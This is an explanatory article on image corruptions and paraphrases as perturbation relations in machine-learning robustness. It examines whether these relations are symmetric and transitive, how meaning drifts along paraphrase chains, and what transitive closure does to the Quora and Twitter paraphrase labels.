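# Image corruption and paraphrase as perturbation relations: direction, repetition and chaining

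## Perturbation sets, corruptions and paraphrases

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not affect the answer. For example, a photograph of a bus still shows a bus in fog, and a complaint is still a complaint when the customer words it differently. Classifiers, which assign labels such as "bus" or "complaint" to inputs, are often not robust. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, tested an ordinarily trained classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It correctly labelled 95.2% of the unaltered test photographs, but only 67.0% of such photographs after blur, weather effects and similar damage.

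A robustness claim is incomplete unless it states which changes it covers. These are usually a list of corruptions for images and paraphrases for text. Corruption goes in one direction, from a clean image to a degraded one. Paraphrase works roughly in both directions, but a series of small rewordings can produce a sentence with a different meaning. Both facts affect how useful a robustness claim is.

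### Threat models and the pixel-distance ball

A threat model specifies which changes to an input we assume an adversary, or the world, can make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular error, such as classifying a malicious program as harmless. They advise assuming that the adversary knows how the defence works. Capabilities matter most here, because an adversary with no limits could tamper with the model itself, or alter a picture so heavily that it no longer shows the same thing, and no classifier can withstand that. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

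We treat the weather as an adversary because random testing misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case can find it.

The capabilities in a threat model determine a perturbation set, written S(x), which contains all the altered versions of an input x that the threat model allows. The input x, before any change, is the source. Wong and Kolter describe S(x) informally as the examples "considered to be equivalent to x". An attack is then a search problem:

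maximise ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)

Here h is the classifier, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated set.

The simplest perturbation set for images is a ball around the source:

S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

The symbol δ stands for the list of changes to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ₚ for the size of those changes under a chosen measure, and ε for the largest size allowed. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with value 100 may take any value from 92 to 108, and every other pixel may also change by up to 8, independently of the rest. Checking whether a picture belongs to the set takes one subtraction per pixel.

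Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. They defend it because it is exact, and because a model that fails inside such a small ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a model can also fail under realistic conditions without failing inside the ball. The threat model also assumes that a small enough change in pixel values never changes what the picture shows. Requiring a small change is not always the right test, since altered malware can differ greatly from the original and still do its damage.

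### Sets that no formula describes

Many harmless changes fall outside the ball. Shifting a photograph two pixels to the left changes the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8, although the content is the same. Shifts and rotations have formulas of their own, but Wong and Kolter call changes such as graffiti on a road sign or moving light in a room "virtually impossible to write down as a formal set of equations".

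What one can often do is collect examples. One dataset that Wong and Kolter use has a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and any two photographs of one scene make a pair. From many pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x, they train a generator g, a model that takes an input and a random code and returns an altered version of the input. The learned perturbation set is everything the generator can return from codes of limited size:

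S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The code z is a list of numbers that selects the alteration. One value of z might add fog to the picture and another might blur it. The generator alters the input x, and supplying x to it is called conditioning. The number ε is now the latent radius, which limits the size of the code rather than the change in brightness, and so determines how large the learned set is.

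This gives a computer a definite set to search, and accuracy can fall sharply as a result. The classifier that scored 67.0% on damaged photographs scored 20.1% when an attacker could pick the worst picture within a latent radius of 2.7. At a radius of 10.2 it scored 10.1%, about the same as guessing among ten categories. The difference comes from the attacker's freedom to choose and from the radius. These figures describe one classifier and one type of damage.

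Anyone can check by arithmetic whether a picture is in a pixel ball, but a learned set has no such independent test of membership. A picture belongs if the generator returns it, and the generator returns something for every code. In Wong and Kolter's corruption set, gradually changing the code z leads from fog through defocus blur to a coarse, blocky picture. The intermediate pictures need not match any corruption in the training data. Most of them are probably reasonable blends, but the formula counts them as versions of x whether or not a person would agree, so the quality of a learned set needs to be checked separately.

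### Reflexive, symmetric and transitive relations

A perturbation set also defines a relation, which is a rule that holds between some pairs of items and not others. Here, x is related to y when y is in S(x). Liben-Nowell (2021) describes the relevant properties in *Relations*, a textbook chapter on discrete mathematics.

A relation is reflexive if every item is related to itself. "Has the same number of letters as" is a reflexive relation among English words, but "sat next to" is not a reflexive relation among students in a classroom, since nobody sits next to herself.

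A relation is symmetric if, whenever x is related to y, y is related to x. "Sat next to" is symmetric because if Alice sat next to Bob, Bob sat next to Alice. "Arrived before" is directional, meaning it can hold from x to y without holding from y to x.

A relation is transitive if x related to y and y related to z always gives x related to z. For example, if Alice arrived before Bob, and Bob before Charlie, then Alice arrived before Charlie. "Sat next to" is not transitive, because Bob may be sitting between Alice and Charlie. Equivalently, as Liben-Nowell puts it, applying a transitive relation twice yields no new connections.

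An equivalence relation has all three properties. For example, "lives in the same town as" divides people into towns, with each person in exactly one, and following the relation from person to person never leads to another town.

Closeness is not an equivalence relation because it is not transitive. Liben-Nowell uses the example of numbers that differ by at most 0.5. The number 2.5 is close to both 2.0 and 3.0, but 2.0 and 3.0 are not close to each other. The same is true of the pixel ball. With a budget of 8, a pixel can go from 100 to 108 and then from 108 to 116, which lies outside the ball around 100. Thirty-two such steps are enough to turn any picture into any other. The transitive closure of a relation also links any two items connected by a chain of related items, so for the pixel ball it links every picture to every other.

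So when Wong and Kolter speak of examples "considered to be equivalent to x", they use the word in its everyday sense, not its mathematical one. A learned set is guaranteed even fewer of the properties of an equivalence relation than a ball is. Its formula does not guarantee that the relation is symmetric or transitive, and the relation is reflexive only if some allowed code returns the source unchanged.

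### Image corruption

An image corruption is a function c that takes a clean image x and returns a degraded one, c(x). The standard collection comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies 15 types of corruption to test images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions in all.

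Defocus blur occurs when the image is out of focus, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. The benchmark imitates fog with an artificial cloud that is different for every picture. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding some of the detail, which leaves visible flaws. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all their corrupted pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with added noise in their collection has two corruptions, first the noise and then the compression.

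These corruption functions lose information. Two sharp photographs that differ only in fine texture can look almost the same after heavy blur, and a viewer cannot tell from the blurred picture which one it came from. The relation "is a corrupted version of" is therefore usually directional.

Whether an image keeps its label depends on how severe the corruption is. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that a corruption can be benign or destructive depending on its strength, and that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. If fog completely hides the bus in a picture x, the corrupted picture is still formally c(x), but it is hard to maintain that it is equivalent to x.

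Their measure of robustness is also an average, the probability that the classifier is right on c(x), with corruptions c weighted roughly by how often they occur. Wong and Kolter turned part of the same collection, 12 corruptions at the highest severity, into a worst-case threat model, and acknowledge that its makers had not intended it for this. This use places a stricter requirement on S(x), because a few pictures that no longer show their subject have little effect on an average but can determine the worst-case result.

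### Paraphrase

Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, distinguish strict paraphrase from quasi-paraphrase. Under the strict standard, which comes from logic, two sentences are paraphrases only if they have exactly the same meaning. Linguists generally accept the looser notion of quasi-paraphrase, which Bhagat and Hovy define as "sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning using different words".

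Their examples show how much "approximately" allows. "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each" has a near-exact paraphrase with "accommodate" in place of "seat". They also accept "cram in", which adds criticism, and "might accommodate", which adds doubt. They list 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases, from swapping synonyms to changing the tense, and write each with a two-way arrow.

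They also ran a small test of the list, in which two annotators judged ten sentence pairs for each kind of change. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym substitutions as paraphrases, 80% of changes in modality, such as adding "might", and 30% of changes that replaced a device with the person who operates it ("the plane took off", "the pilot took off"). Their agreement was a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are rough because ten pairs per category is very few, but people still disagree about a fair number of paraphrases even after a single change.

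A more recent definition sounds stricter. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that "carry the same meaning but can use different words and structures", but stresses that the judgement depends on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases if the club is a nightclub, but not if it is a sports club.

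Paraphrase is an equivalence relation if it requires exact sameness of meaning, but not if approximate sameness is enough. Exact sameness is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Approximate sameness, like closeness between numbers, is not transitive, because small differences can add up. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups a language model's outputs by meaning. Semantic equivalence is formally transitive, but the paper's automatic check sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so a single correct grouping is not guaranteed. The paper reports no noticeable trouble from this, because the cases were usually clear-cut. That is reassuring for grouping outputs, but it is weaker evidence about a program that rewords a sentence repeatedly, since such a program produces long runs of near-equivalents by design.

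### A chain of four sentences

A chain is a sequence of changes, each made to the result of the one before. Bhagat and Hovy print a short one themselves: "Chris is slim", "Chris is slender", "Chris is skinny". A slightly longer example shows the problem more clearly:

- A: "The clinic is open most evenings."
- B: "The clinic is usually open in the evening."
- C: "The clinic is usually open late."
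- D: "The clinic is often open late at night."

Most readers would accept each neighbouring pair as a paraphrase. A and B differ only in where they put the idea of "most". C replaces "in the evening" with "late", a natural description of a clinic open after office hours. D replaces "usually" with "often" and "late" with "late at night". But if a clinic closes at eight o'clock, five evenings a week, A is true of it and D is false. Much of the change in meaning comes from the word "late", which means "after office hours" when C is compared with B and "near midnight" when C is compared with D. Wahle's point about context applies here, because C is a fair paraphrase of both B and D, but on a different reading for each.

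The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes an ancient puzzle with the same pattern. In the puzzle, one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and one more grain never seems to make the difference, so a million grains do not make a heap. Philosophers still disagree about which part of the reasoning fails. Some hold that there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, and others that there is no fact about where it lies. A person building a perturbation set does not have to settle this, because they can compare D with A directly. Drift is the change of meaning that builds up along a chain, measured against the source.

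Drift can cause classification errors in practice. Suppose a health service uses a classifier to mark which clinics offer night care. If S(A) contains D, a certificate for that set guarantees that A and D receive the same label. Because their correct labels differ, the classifier must be wrong about one of the two sentences, even if the guarantee is mathematically valid.

Anyone defining or judging a perturbation set therefore needs to know whether the generator starts from the source or from the received input, which is what the deployed system sees and could already be a foggy photograph or sentence C. Repetition raises a different question, whether a second pass of the same blur or compression damages the picture further or leaves it much as it was. Chaining, where each change starts from the result of the last, raises the question of how many steps can be taken before the drift is too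 large for the label to hold.

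## Checking whether a relation runs in both directions

Anyone who builds a learned perturbation set has to decide whether each training pair also holds in reverse. Wong and Kolter's lighting pairs hold in both directions, but in their corruption data the clean image always comes first. The wrong choice changes which inputs an attacker can reach from a given starting point, and so which inputs a certificate covers. The basic check for images is whether the original can be recovered from the altered version, and for text it is whether each sentence entails the other.

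### Recovering the original image

A corruption is lossy if two different originals can produce the same result, and invertible if they never can.

Pixelation is lossy because it replaces each block of pixels with the block's average. If a two-by-two block averages 100, its four pixels may all have been 100, or they may have been 40, 160, 90 and 110. With whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255, 8,752,741 combinations of four pixels average exactly 100, and there is no way to tell from the pixelated picture which one was there.

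Blur can also erase fine patterns, making different images identical. Suppose a blur gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One-pixel stripes with values 90, 110, 90, 110 become 100 everywhere, and a plain grey surface of 100 stays at 100. Software that sharpens the result can only add detail typical of photographs, which may not be the detail the blur removed.

Brightening loses information when it pushes pixels past the top of the scale. If we add 40 to every pixel and set anything above 255 to 255, all 41 values from 215 to 255 become 255, and a sky full of pale clouds turns into a blank white area.

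It is less obvious whether fog can be reversed. In a simple model, each foggy pixel is a mixture, (1 − t)·x + t·f, where x is the original value, f is the brightness of the fog and t is its thickness. Someone who knew t and f could solve for x, but a viewer usually knows neither. With t = 0.5, a foggy value of 180 could come from an original of 160 behind fog of brightness 200, or from 140 behind fog of brightness 220. In thick fog, rounding loses more information. At t = 0.9, the 256 possible original values are reduced to about 26 foggy values.

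Other changes lose no information. If every pixel in a picture lies between 8 and 247, we can add 8 to all of them and later subtract 8 to recover the original. Shifting a picture two pixels to the left is also reversible, except for the two columns that fall off the edge, which do not matter if they held only plain background. The standard benchmark counts brightness among its corruptions, so we cannot tell from the word "corruption" whether a relation runs in both directions. Each corruption needs its own check, at the severity the threat model allows.

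A relation is symmetric only if the threat model also allows the reverse change, so being able to recover the original input is not enough. If the threat model allows brightening by up to 8 but no darkening, the relation runs in only one direction even though no information is lost. Allowing shifts from −8 to +8 makes it symmetric.

Random noise shows the opposite mismatch. It fails the recovery test because nobody can subtract the noise without knowing its exact values. But if the noise is as likely to lower a pixel by any given amount as to raise it by that amount, then, ignoring clipping, the chance of getting the noisy picture from the clean one equals the chance of getting the clean picture from the noisy one. A viewer would still call only the noisy picture damaged.

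### Mutual entailment

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The clinic is open until midnight every night" entails "The clinic is open every night", but the second does not entail the first, because the clinic might close at eight. Two sentences pass the test for having the same meaning if each entails the other, which is called mutual or two-way entailment.

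A person can check whether two texts meet the strict, logical standard of paraphrase by asking whether each entails the other. In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues call mutual entailment wrong as a definition of paraphrase because the pairs in paraphrase collections often fail it. It is still a good test for finding pairs whose order matters.

The test also doesn't depend on shared wording. In 2021, researchers asked people to write pairs of sentences that implied each other but shared as few words and as little structure as possible. Existing paraphrase classifiers did barely better than random guessing on these pairs, though training on them improved the results. A checker that relies on overlapping words will reject fair paraphrases and, as the clinic example suggests, accept unfair ones.

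A pair that fails in one direction may still be usable, depending on the label. Suppose the label records whether a text establishes some fact F, such as "the clinic is open after ten at night". If x′ entails x, and x establishes F, then x′ establishes F too. So replacing a sentence with a stronger one can change the correct label from "no" to "yes", as when "open every night" becomes "open until midnight every night", but never from "yes" to "no". Replacing a sentence with a weaker one can likewise change the label from "yes" to "no" but never the reverse. This rule applies only to labels about what a text establishes, and not to sentiment, where "cram in" and "seat" may differ in tone while reporting the same fact.

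### One-way pairs in paraphrase collections

Not all of Bhagat and Hovy's examples run in both directions, although they are written with two-way arrows. The table puts the more specific sentence, if there is one, on the left. The entailment judgements are strict, and some readers would be more lenient.

| Operation | Example | Left entails right | Right entails left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of voice | Pat loves Chris / Chris is loved by Pat | Yes | Yes |
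| General/specific | Pat is flying in this Saturday / this weekend | Yes | No |
| Metaphor | Driving through a wall of fog / through fog | Yes | No |
| Semantic implication | Eliminating the terrorists / fighting them | Roughly | No |
| Change of modality | Google bought YouTube / must buy YouTube | No | No |
| Approximate number | At least 23 soldiers / about 25 soldiers | No | No |

Annotators accepted 80% of the general/specific changes and 95% of the approximate numbers as paraphrases, so a human-approved collection can still contain many pairs where entailment does not hold in both directions.

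The share of paraphrases that fail in at least one direction depends on the collection. Bhagat and Hovy also counted the changes in 60 sentence pairs from two corpora. Four kinds of change that often fail in at least one direction (general/specific, part/whole, modality and implication) made up 6% of the changes in one corpus and 7% in the other. Another 32% of the changes in the second corpus relied on outside knowledge, such as using "Bush" for "the government", and whether those run both ways depends on what the reader knows.

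The share is much higher in the Paraphrase Database, a collection of more than 150 million paraphrase rules that a program extracted by pivoting through other languages. Two English phrases count as paraphrases if they share a foreign translation. This method finds "distant" and "remote", but also "tower" and "building", "heroin" and "drug", and even "nobody" and "someone". Pavlick and colleagues paid online workers to label the relation between phrases, with five workers on each pair and the majority deciding. The supplement to *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing* gives the counts for 9,603 pairs:

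- 811 pairs (8%) were equivalent.
- 2,501 pairs (26%) held one way only, with one phrase more specific than the other.
- 722 pairs (8%) were opposites or excluded each other.
- 5,547 pairs (58%) were unrelated or related in some other way.

In about three in four pairs where at least one phrase implied the other, the implication ran only one way. Two details make this figure less certain. The researchers chose phrases that occur in a particular set of entailment problems, and the mix of labels varies across the database. Equivalence is the most common label in its smallest, most precise edition, and unrelated pairs are the most common in its largest. The workers also labelled 20% of a set of dictionary synonyms as one-way, so some of the 2,501 pairs may be near-synonyms.

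Pavlick and colleagues then trained a program to label the rest. It was right 79% of the time on pairs like those in its training data. On a random sample from the whole database, only 17% of its one-way labels were correct, compared with 67% of its equivalence labels. Most of the wrong one-way labels were on equivalent pairs, which is a fairly harmless error for many uses. But such labels alone are not reliable enough for removing one-way pairs from a large collection.

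Direction made little difference to an automatic reasoning system that used the database. The system reached 77.5% accuracy when it treated every pair in one edition as equivalent, and 78.0% when it used the program's labels. But these accuracies are averages over a test set, and a worst-case attacker will look for the pairs where direction matters.

The entailment test also has to use whole sentences, because the sentence around a phrase can reverse the direction of entailment. "She entered the tower" entails "She entered the building", but "Nobody entered the building" entails "Nobody entered the tower" and not the reverse.

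### Forward and backward likelihood

A generator may be far more likely to produce one sentence from another than the reverse, even when the two mean exactly the same thing. The forward likelihood, P(x′|x), is the probability that the generator returns x′ when it starts from x, and the backward likelihood, P(x|x′), is the probability that it returns x when it starts from x′.

Take "The meeting commenced at nine" and "The meeting started at nine". Suppose a set of training pairs contains the "commenced" sentence 100 times, and in 40 of those its partner is the "started" sentence. The "started" sentence is much more common and appears in 4,000 pairs, including the same 40. If the generator learns these frequencies exactly and we train it on every pair in both orders, then:

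P(started | commenced) = 40/100 = 0.40

P(commenced | started) = 40/4,000 = 0.01

The relation and the training data are both symmetric, but the forward likelihood is 40 times the backward one. This is only because one wording is more common than the other.

The condition that captures this is called detailed balance. It requires a set of positive weights π, one for each sentence, such that for every pair

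π(x) · P(x′|x) = π(x′) · P(x|x′)

With the frequencies 100 and 4,000 as weights, both sides equal 40. In general, a generator that exactly reproduces the frequencies in a symmetric set of pairs satisfies detailed balance, with each sentence's frequency as its weight. If such a generator repeatedly rewords its own output, in the long run it will move from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x.

Two sentences can always satisfy the condition if both likelihoods are above zero, but three may not. Add "The meeting began at nine", and suppose we measure these probabilities in an actual generator:

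| Starting from | to "commenced" | to "started" | to "began" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "commenced" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "started" | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| "began" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

If we multiply the three balance equations around the loop, the weights cancel, so the product of the probabilities must be the same in both directions. Going from "started" to "began" to "commenced" and back to "started" gives 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0016, while going the other way gives 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0003. No weights can satisfy all three equations, so word frequency cannot explain all the differences between forward and backward likelihood. Training pairs that run only from specific to general can also make balance impossible. If the generator often turns "tower" into "building" but never the reverse, no positive weights will balance the two.

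The learned set can be asymmetric even when detailed balance holds. Suppose the set keeps every rewording with a probability of at least 0.05, a limit that plays much the same role as the latent radius. In the table, "started" and "began" are in the set around "commenced", but "commenced" is in neither of their sets. An attacker who rewrites "started" as "commenced" therefore preserves the meaning but leaves the set that the certificate covers. The first pair of figures, 0.40 and 0.01, is enough to show this asymmetry and is consistent with detailed balance.

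One way to make the relation symmetric is to include x′ if either the forward or the backward likelihood passes the limit, but this enlarges the set. The rule works only for pairs that pass the entailment test, since it would otherwise include one-way pairs in reverse. Studies of paraphrasers that repeatedly rework their own output also use backward likelihood, in the form of reverse perplexity.

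### Classifiers that depend on the order of the sentences

Large sets take too long to check by hand, so most builders use a classifier that labels a pair of sentences "paraphrase" or "not paraphrase". The label should not depend on the order of the sentences, but it often does.

Chen, Ji and Evans tested BERT, a language model, after training it to detect paraphrases in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020). When they swapped the two sentences, its label changed for 3.7% of question pairs from Quora, 7.1% of pairs from Twitter and 8.5% of pairs from MRPC, a Microsoft collection of news sentences. BERT takes the two sentences as one sequence, so swapping them changes the input. The model trained on Quora also labelled 2.4% of sentences as not being paraphrases of themselves, so it was not reliably reflexive.

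A simpler model that only compares counts of words and word pairs never changed its answer in the swap test, but its accuracy on the Quora questions was just 65%, against 90% for BERT. Passing a swap test is therefore a minimum requirement and gives little evidence that the labels are right.

Chen and colleagues roughly halved the problem by training on each pair in both orders. Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, also trained on reversed pairs, but BERT still changed its answer on 3.4% of Quora question pairs and 8.9% of MRPC pairs when the order was swapped. The two experiments split the data differently, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but training on reversed pairs clearly does not eliminate the problem.

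Kumar and Joshi then added a term to the training objective that penalises the model when its two answers differ. With the more effective version, the MRPC rate fell from 8.9% to 2.3%. The same training reduced accuracy from 87.9% to 71.2% on a dataset where the model must decide whether a passage answers a question, a task that should depend on order. This is a reason to train a swap-consistent paraphrase classifier and a one-way entailment classifier separately when both are needed.

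Their error analysis also suggests that an answer that changes when the sentences are swapped can be informative. They examined 30 MRPC pairs on which BERT's answer depended on the order. In 13 of them, one sentence lacked a detail that the other contained, such as the number of people missing after an accident. Human annotators had accepted these pairs as paraphrases, but in pairs like these only the more detailed sentence entails the other. Consistency training changed the model's answer on most of them, which made it agree with the annotators but removed a hint that the entailment ran in one direction.

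Results for large language models are newer but less direct. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o 1,725 MRPC pairs in both orders. GPT-4o's F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.74 to 0.72 without worked examples in the prompt, and from 0.77 to 0.76 with them. The F1 of the smaller GPT-4o mini hardly changed. A small change in F1 can hide many changed answers. If 50 answers go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, F1 barely moves, although 100 answers depend on the order. Both models are now old, so these numbers don't estimate how a current model would do, but they are a reason to run the test on one.

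*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares how many facts a language model accepts in one form with how many it accepts in the logically equivalent reversed form, as when "X is the parent of Y" becomes "Y is the child of X". It links the difference to how often the entities appear in the model's training data. Bhagat and Hovy's converse substitution makes the same type of change, turning "Google bought YouTube" into "YouTube was sold to Google", so a model's judgment of it may also depend partly on how common the names are in the training data.

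Language models that check entailment may also miss some one-way changes more than others. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), all seven models tested were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it more certain. The detection score was 0.445 for extending a claim to a new domain and 0.210 for deleting a hedge, although both edits would be equally clear to a reader. The models were grading edited claims, not labelling entailment. Even so, an automatic two-way check could easily pass "The drug causes drowsiness" and "The drug may cause drowsiness" as equivalent, so a human should look at changes in certainty.

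### A procedure for a proposed set

These checks should sample the generator's own output, including outputs near the edge of the latent radius, because the training pairs may be cleaner. If 300 randomly chosen pairs show no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies to typical pairs, but an attacker will search for the ones that fail.

1. **Swap test.** Give the classifier each pair in both orders and count the changed answers, not just the change in accuracy. A failure here is a fault in the checker and says nothing definite about the pair. If the threat model relies on that checker, membership in S(x) depends on an accident of formatting. Averaging the two scores gives a single answer but, as Kumar and Joshi point out, it masks the model's mistakes without correcting them. A person should judge the pairs that changed. BECEL, a benchmark that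 *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) uses, supplies ready-made swapped pairs with the label each should receive.

2. **Two-way entailment.** Ask separately whether x entails x′ and whether x′ entails x, using whole sentences. If only one direction holds, the relation is directional, and the threat model should state whether it allows changes that drop information, changes that add it, or both. Training pairs of this kind should stay in their original order. If neither direction holds, the pair belongs in the set only if the label clearly does not depend on the difference. For images, the matching questions are whether the altered picture determines the original and whether the threat model allows the change that would restore it.

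3. **Forward and backward likelihood.** For pairs that pass the entailment test, compare P(x′|x) with P(x|x′), allowing for how common each sentence is. A large gap does not make the paraphrase unfair. It means that the learned set may omit inputs with the same meaning as the source, so a guarantee for S(x) covers fewer rewordings than its description suggests. Adding reversed training pairs may narrow the gap, and including a pair when either likelihood is high enough closes it for that pair. Otherwise the threat model should state that the set contains what the generator tends to produce from x, and not everything that means the same as x.

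## Checking whether paraphrase labels can be chained

A paraphrase collection has labels for only a small fraction of its possible pairs. If annotators accepted A and B as paraphrases, and also B and C, a builder can add A and C to the training data without having anyone check that pair. Adding every pair that such a chain connects gives the transitive closure of the labels. A generator trained on A and C learns to go from one to the other in a single change, so any drift along the chain ends up in the one-step perturbation set.

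Two groups of researchers disagree about whether paraphrase labels can safely be chained. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), who ran the swap test on BERT, call paraphrase "a reflexive, symmetric, and transitive relation" in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, so for them any two sentences joined by a chain of paraphrases mean the same. Shakeel, Karim and Khan (2019), in *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection*, call transitivity a strong property to expect of paraphrase, especially in noisy text such as tweets. They limit a chain to K intermediate texts. With K = 1, A and C count as paraphrases if one text, B, links them. With no limit, the result is the full transitive closure.

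### Closing the Quora labels

Chen and colleagues used Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of question pairs that people labelled as duplicates or not. Two questions are duplicates if the same answer would serve both.

Shakeel and colleagues turned the dataset into a graph, with a point for each question, a positive link between duplicates and a negative link between questions labelled as different. Questions connected by positive links form a cluster, and every pair inside a cluster becomes a paraphrase pair. If a negative link joins two clusters, every question in one becomes a non-paraphrase of every question in the other. In their example, "How can I lose weight quickly?" matches "How can I lose weight fast?", which matches "What are the ways to lose weight as soon as possible?", so the first and third match too. If one of these questions is labelled as different from "Will Trump win US elections?",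 all three become non-paraphrases of it.

The training set grew by 60.7%, from 363,846 pairs to 584,876. The test set grew by 75%, and 27,685 of its 30,304 new pairs were inferred paraphrases.

Sometimes a negative link falls inside a cluster, because people labelled two questions as different although a chain of duplicates connects them. Chen and colleagues found 88 such pairs in the training set and 2 in the test set. They treated all 90 as mislabelled and changed them to "paraphrase". They then trained BERT on four versions of the data, five times each, and averaged the accuracies:

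| Training data | Accuracy on original test set | Accuracy on augmented test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.35% | 89.72% |
| Original, with 88 labels changed | 90.15% | 93.47% |
| Augmented | 90.61% | 93.89% |
| Augmented, with 88 labels changed | 90.96% | 94.21% |

The best version gained 0.6 points on the original test set, which people labeled. The gain of 4.5 points is on the augmented test set, whose new labels come from the closure rule itself, so a model that has learned the rule scores well there whether or not the rule is right. In the second row, changing one training label in about 4,100 raised accuracy on the augmented test set by almost four points and lowered it slightly on the original one. Chen and colleagues credit the corrected labels, but it is hard to see how so few could have such a large effect.

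### Two readings of the 90 conflicts

When labels conflict, the "different" label may be a mistake, one of the links in the chain may be a mistake, or every label may be reasonable and the meaning may have drifted along the chain. The conflict alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

Chen and colleagues print all 90 pairs. Judged by Quora's own standard, whether one answer would serve both questions, they divide roughly as follows:

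- **17 pairs ask the same question**, so the "different" label was an error. One pair asks for the "color" and the "colour" of the sun. Another asks twice how to trademark an invented word.
- **36 pairs ask different questions**, so the chain changed the meaning. One asks whether hamsters can eat carrot and whether they can eat honey. Others ask when people marry and why they marry, or how to lose cellulite on the stomach and on the buttocks.
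- **37 pairs are debatable.** Often one question is narrower, as with recovering deleted messages from "my iPhone 5" and from "an iPhone".

Another reader would group some pairs differently, but real changes of meaning outnumber clear labelling errors by about two to one. So among the clear cases, changing the label to "paraphrase" introduced more errors than it corrected.

Shakeel and colleagues were more cautious, but they also took the full closure on Quora, which they regard as clean text. They found 214 conflicts in a differently divided training set, and each time they likewise kept the inferred label over the one given by people who had compared the two questions directly. They print three of these conflicts as examples of annotation errors. One is the sun pair. Another adds the word "legally" to a question about getting free gift cards. The third pairs "Is pro wrestling fake?" with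 "Wwe is real fight?", which call for opposite yes-or-no answers.

The 90 conflicts also undercount the errors, because a conflict can appear only where someone had already judged the pair, and the closure added more than 114,000 paraphrase pairs across the training and test sets. For example, one conflict pairs a question about how the Sahara's temperatures compare with "other deserts" with a version that names the Thar Desert, and another pairs it with a version that names the Gibson Desert. All three questions are therefore in one cluster, and the closure labels the Thar and Gibson versions as paraphrases of each other. Nobody had labelled that pair as different, so it isn't among the conflicts. Questions about why Italy, Germany and Portugal import saltwater taffy end up together in the same way.

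Errors in negative labels also spread. In an example from Shakeel and colleagues, annotators had labelled "Is there a way to hack Facebook account?" and "How can I hack Facebook?" as different. Extending this mistake to every pair across the two clusters produced many more wrong labels.

### Chained labels on Twitter

The Twitter collection that Shakeel and colleagues used has 3,996 paraphrase pairs and 7,534 non-paraphrase pairs for training. They left out a further 1,533 pairs labelled debatable. The table shows the effect of allowing longer chains. The F1 scores come from versions that added only the reversed and chained paraphrases. The last column is for a model that also used hand-built linguistic features, such as counts of shared words.

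| Chains allowed | Paraphrase entries | Conflicts | F1, learned features | F1, with linguistic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 3,996 | – | 40.2 | 75.4 |
| K = 1 | 30,738 | 4 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| K = 2 | 59,538 | 14 | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| K = 3 | 90,042 | 22 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| No limit | 94,722 | 23 | 58.9 | 62.4 |

The original 3,996 entries include each pair once, while the later figures include each pair in both orders. Counted in both orders, the original data has 7,992 entries, so it grew about 4-fold at K = 1 and 12-fold under full closure, not the 8-fold and 24-fold obtained by comparing the figures directly. The number of distinct pairs rose from 3,996 to 15,369 at K = 1 and 47,361 under full closure.

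The many new pairs produced only 23 conflicts, partly because here too a conflict requires an existing "different" label, and leaving out the debatable pairs removed many of the cases where drift would have shown up.

Shakeel and colleagues advise against full closure for noisy text. In the pairs it produced, they found that "the meaning of text tends to change" along the path. This observation is better evidence than their F1 scores at different values of K. They tested five combinations of added labels, each with and without the linguistic features. K = 1 gave the highest F1 in only three of the ten cases. With linguistic features, the best score at each K was between 66.0 and 67.7. The test set has only 175 paraphrase pairs, so differences this small mean little.

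Chained labels helped the weaker model, which used only learned features, but the best model, with an F1 of 75.4, used no inferred labels. Adding reversed pairs alone lowered its F1 to 69.1, so chaining does not explain the whole drop from inferred labels.

On the Microsoft news sentences, the closure added only 184 distinct pairs and produced no conflicts. Few of those sentences appear in more than one pair, so there was little to chain.

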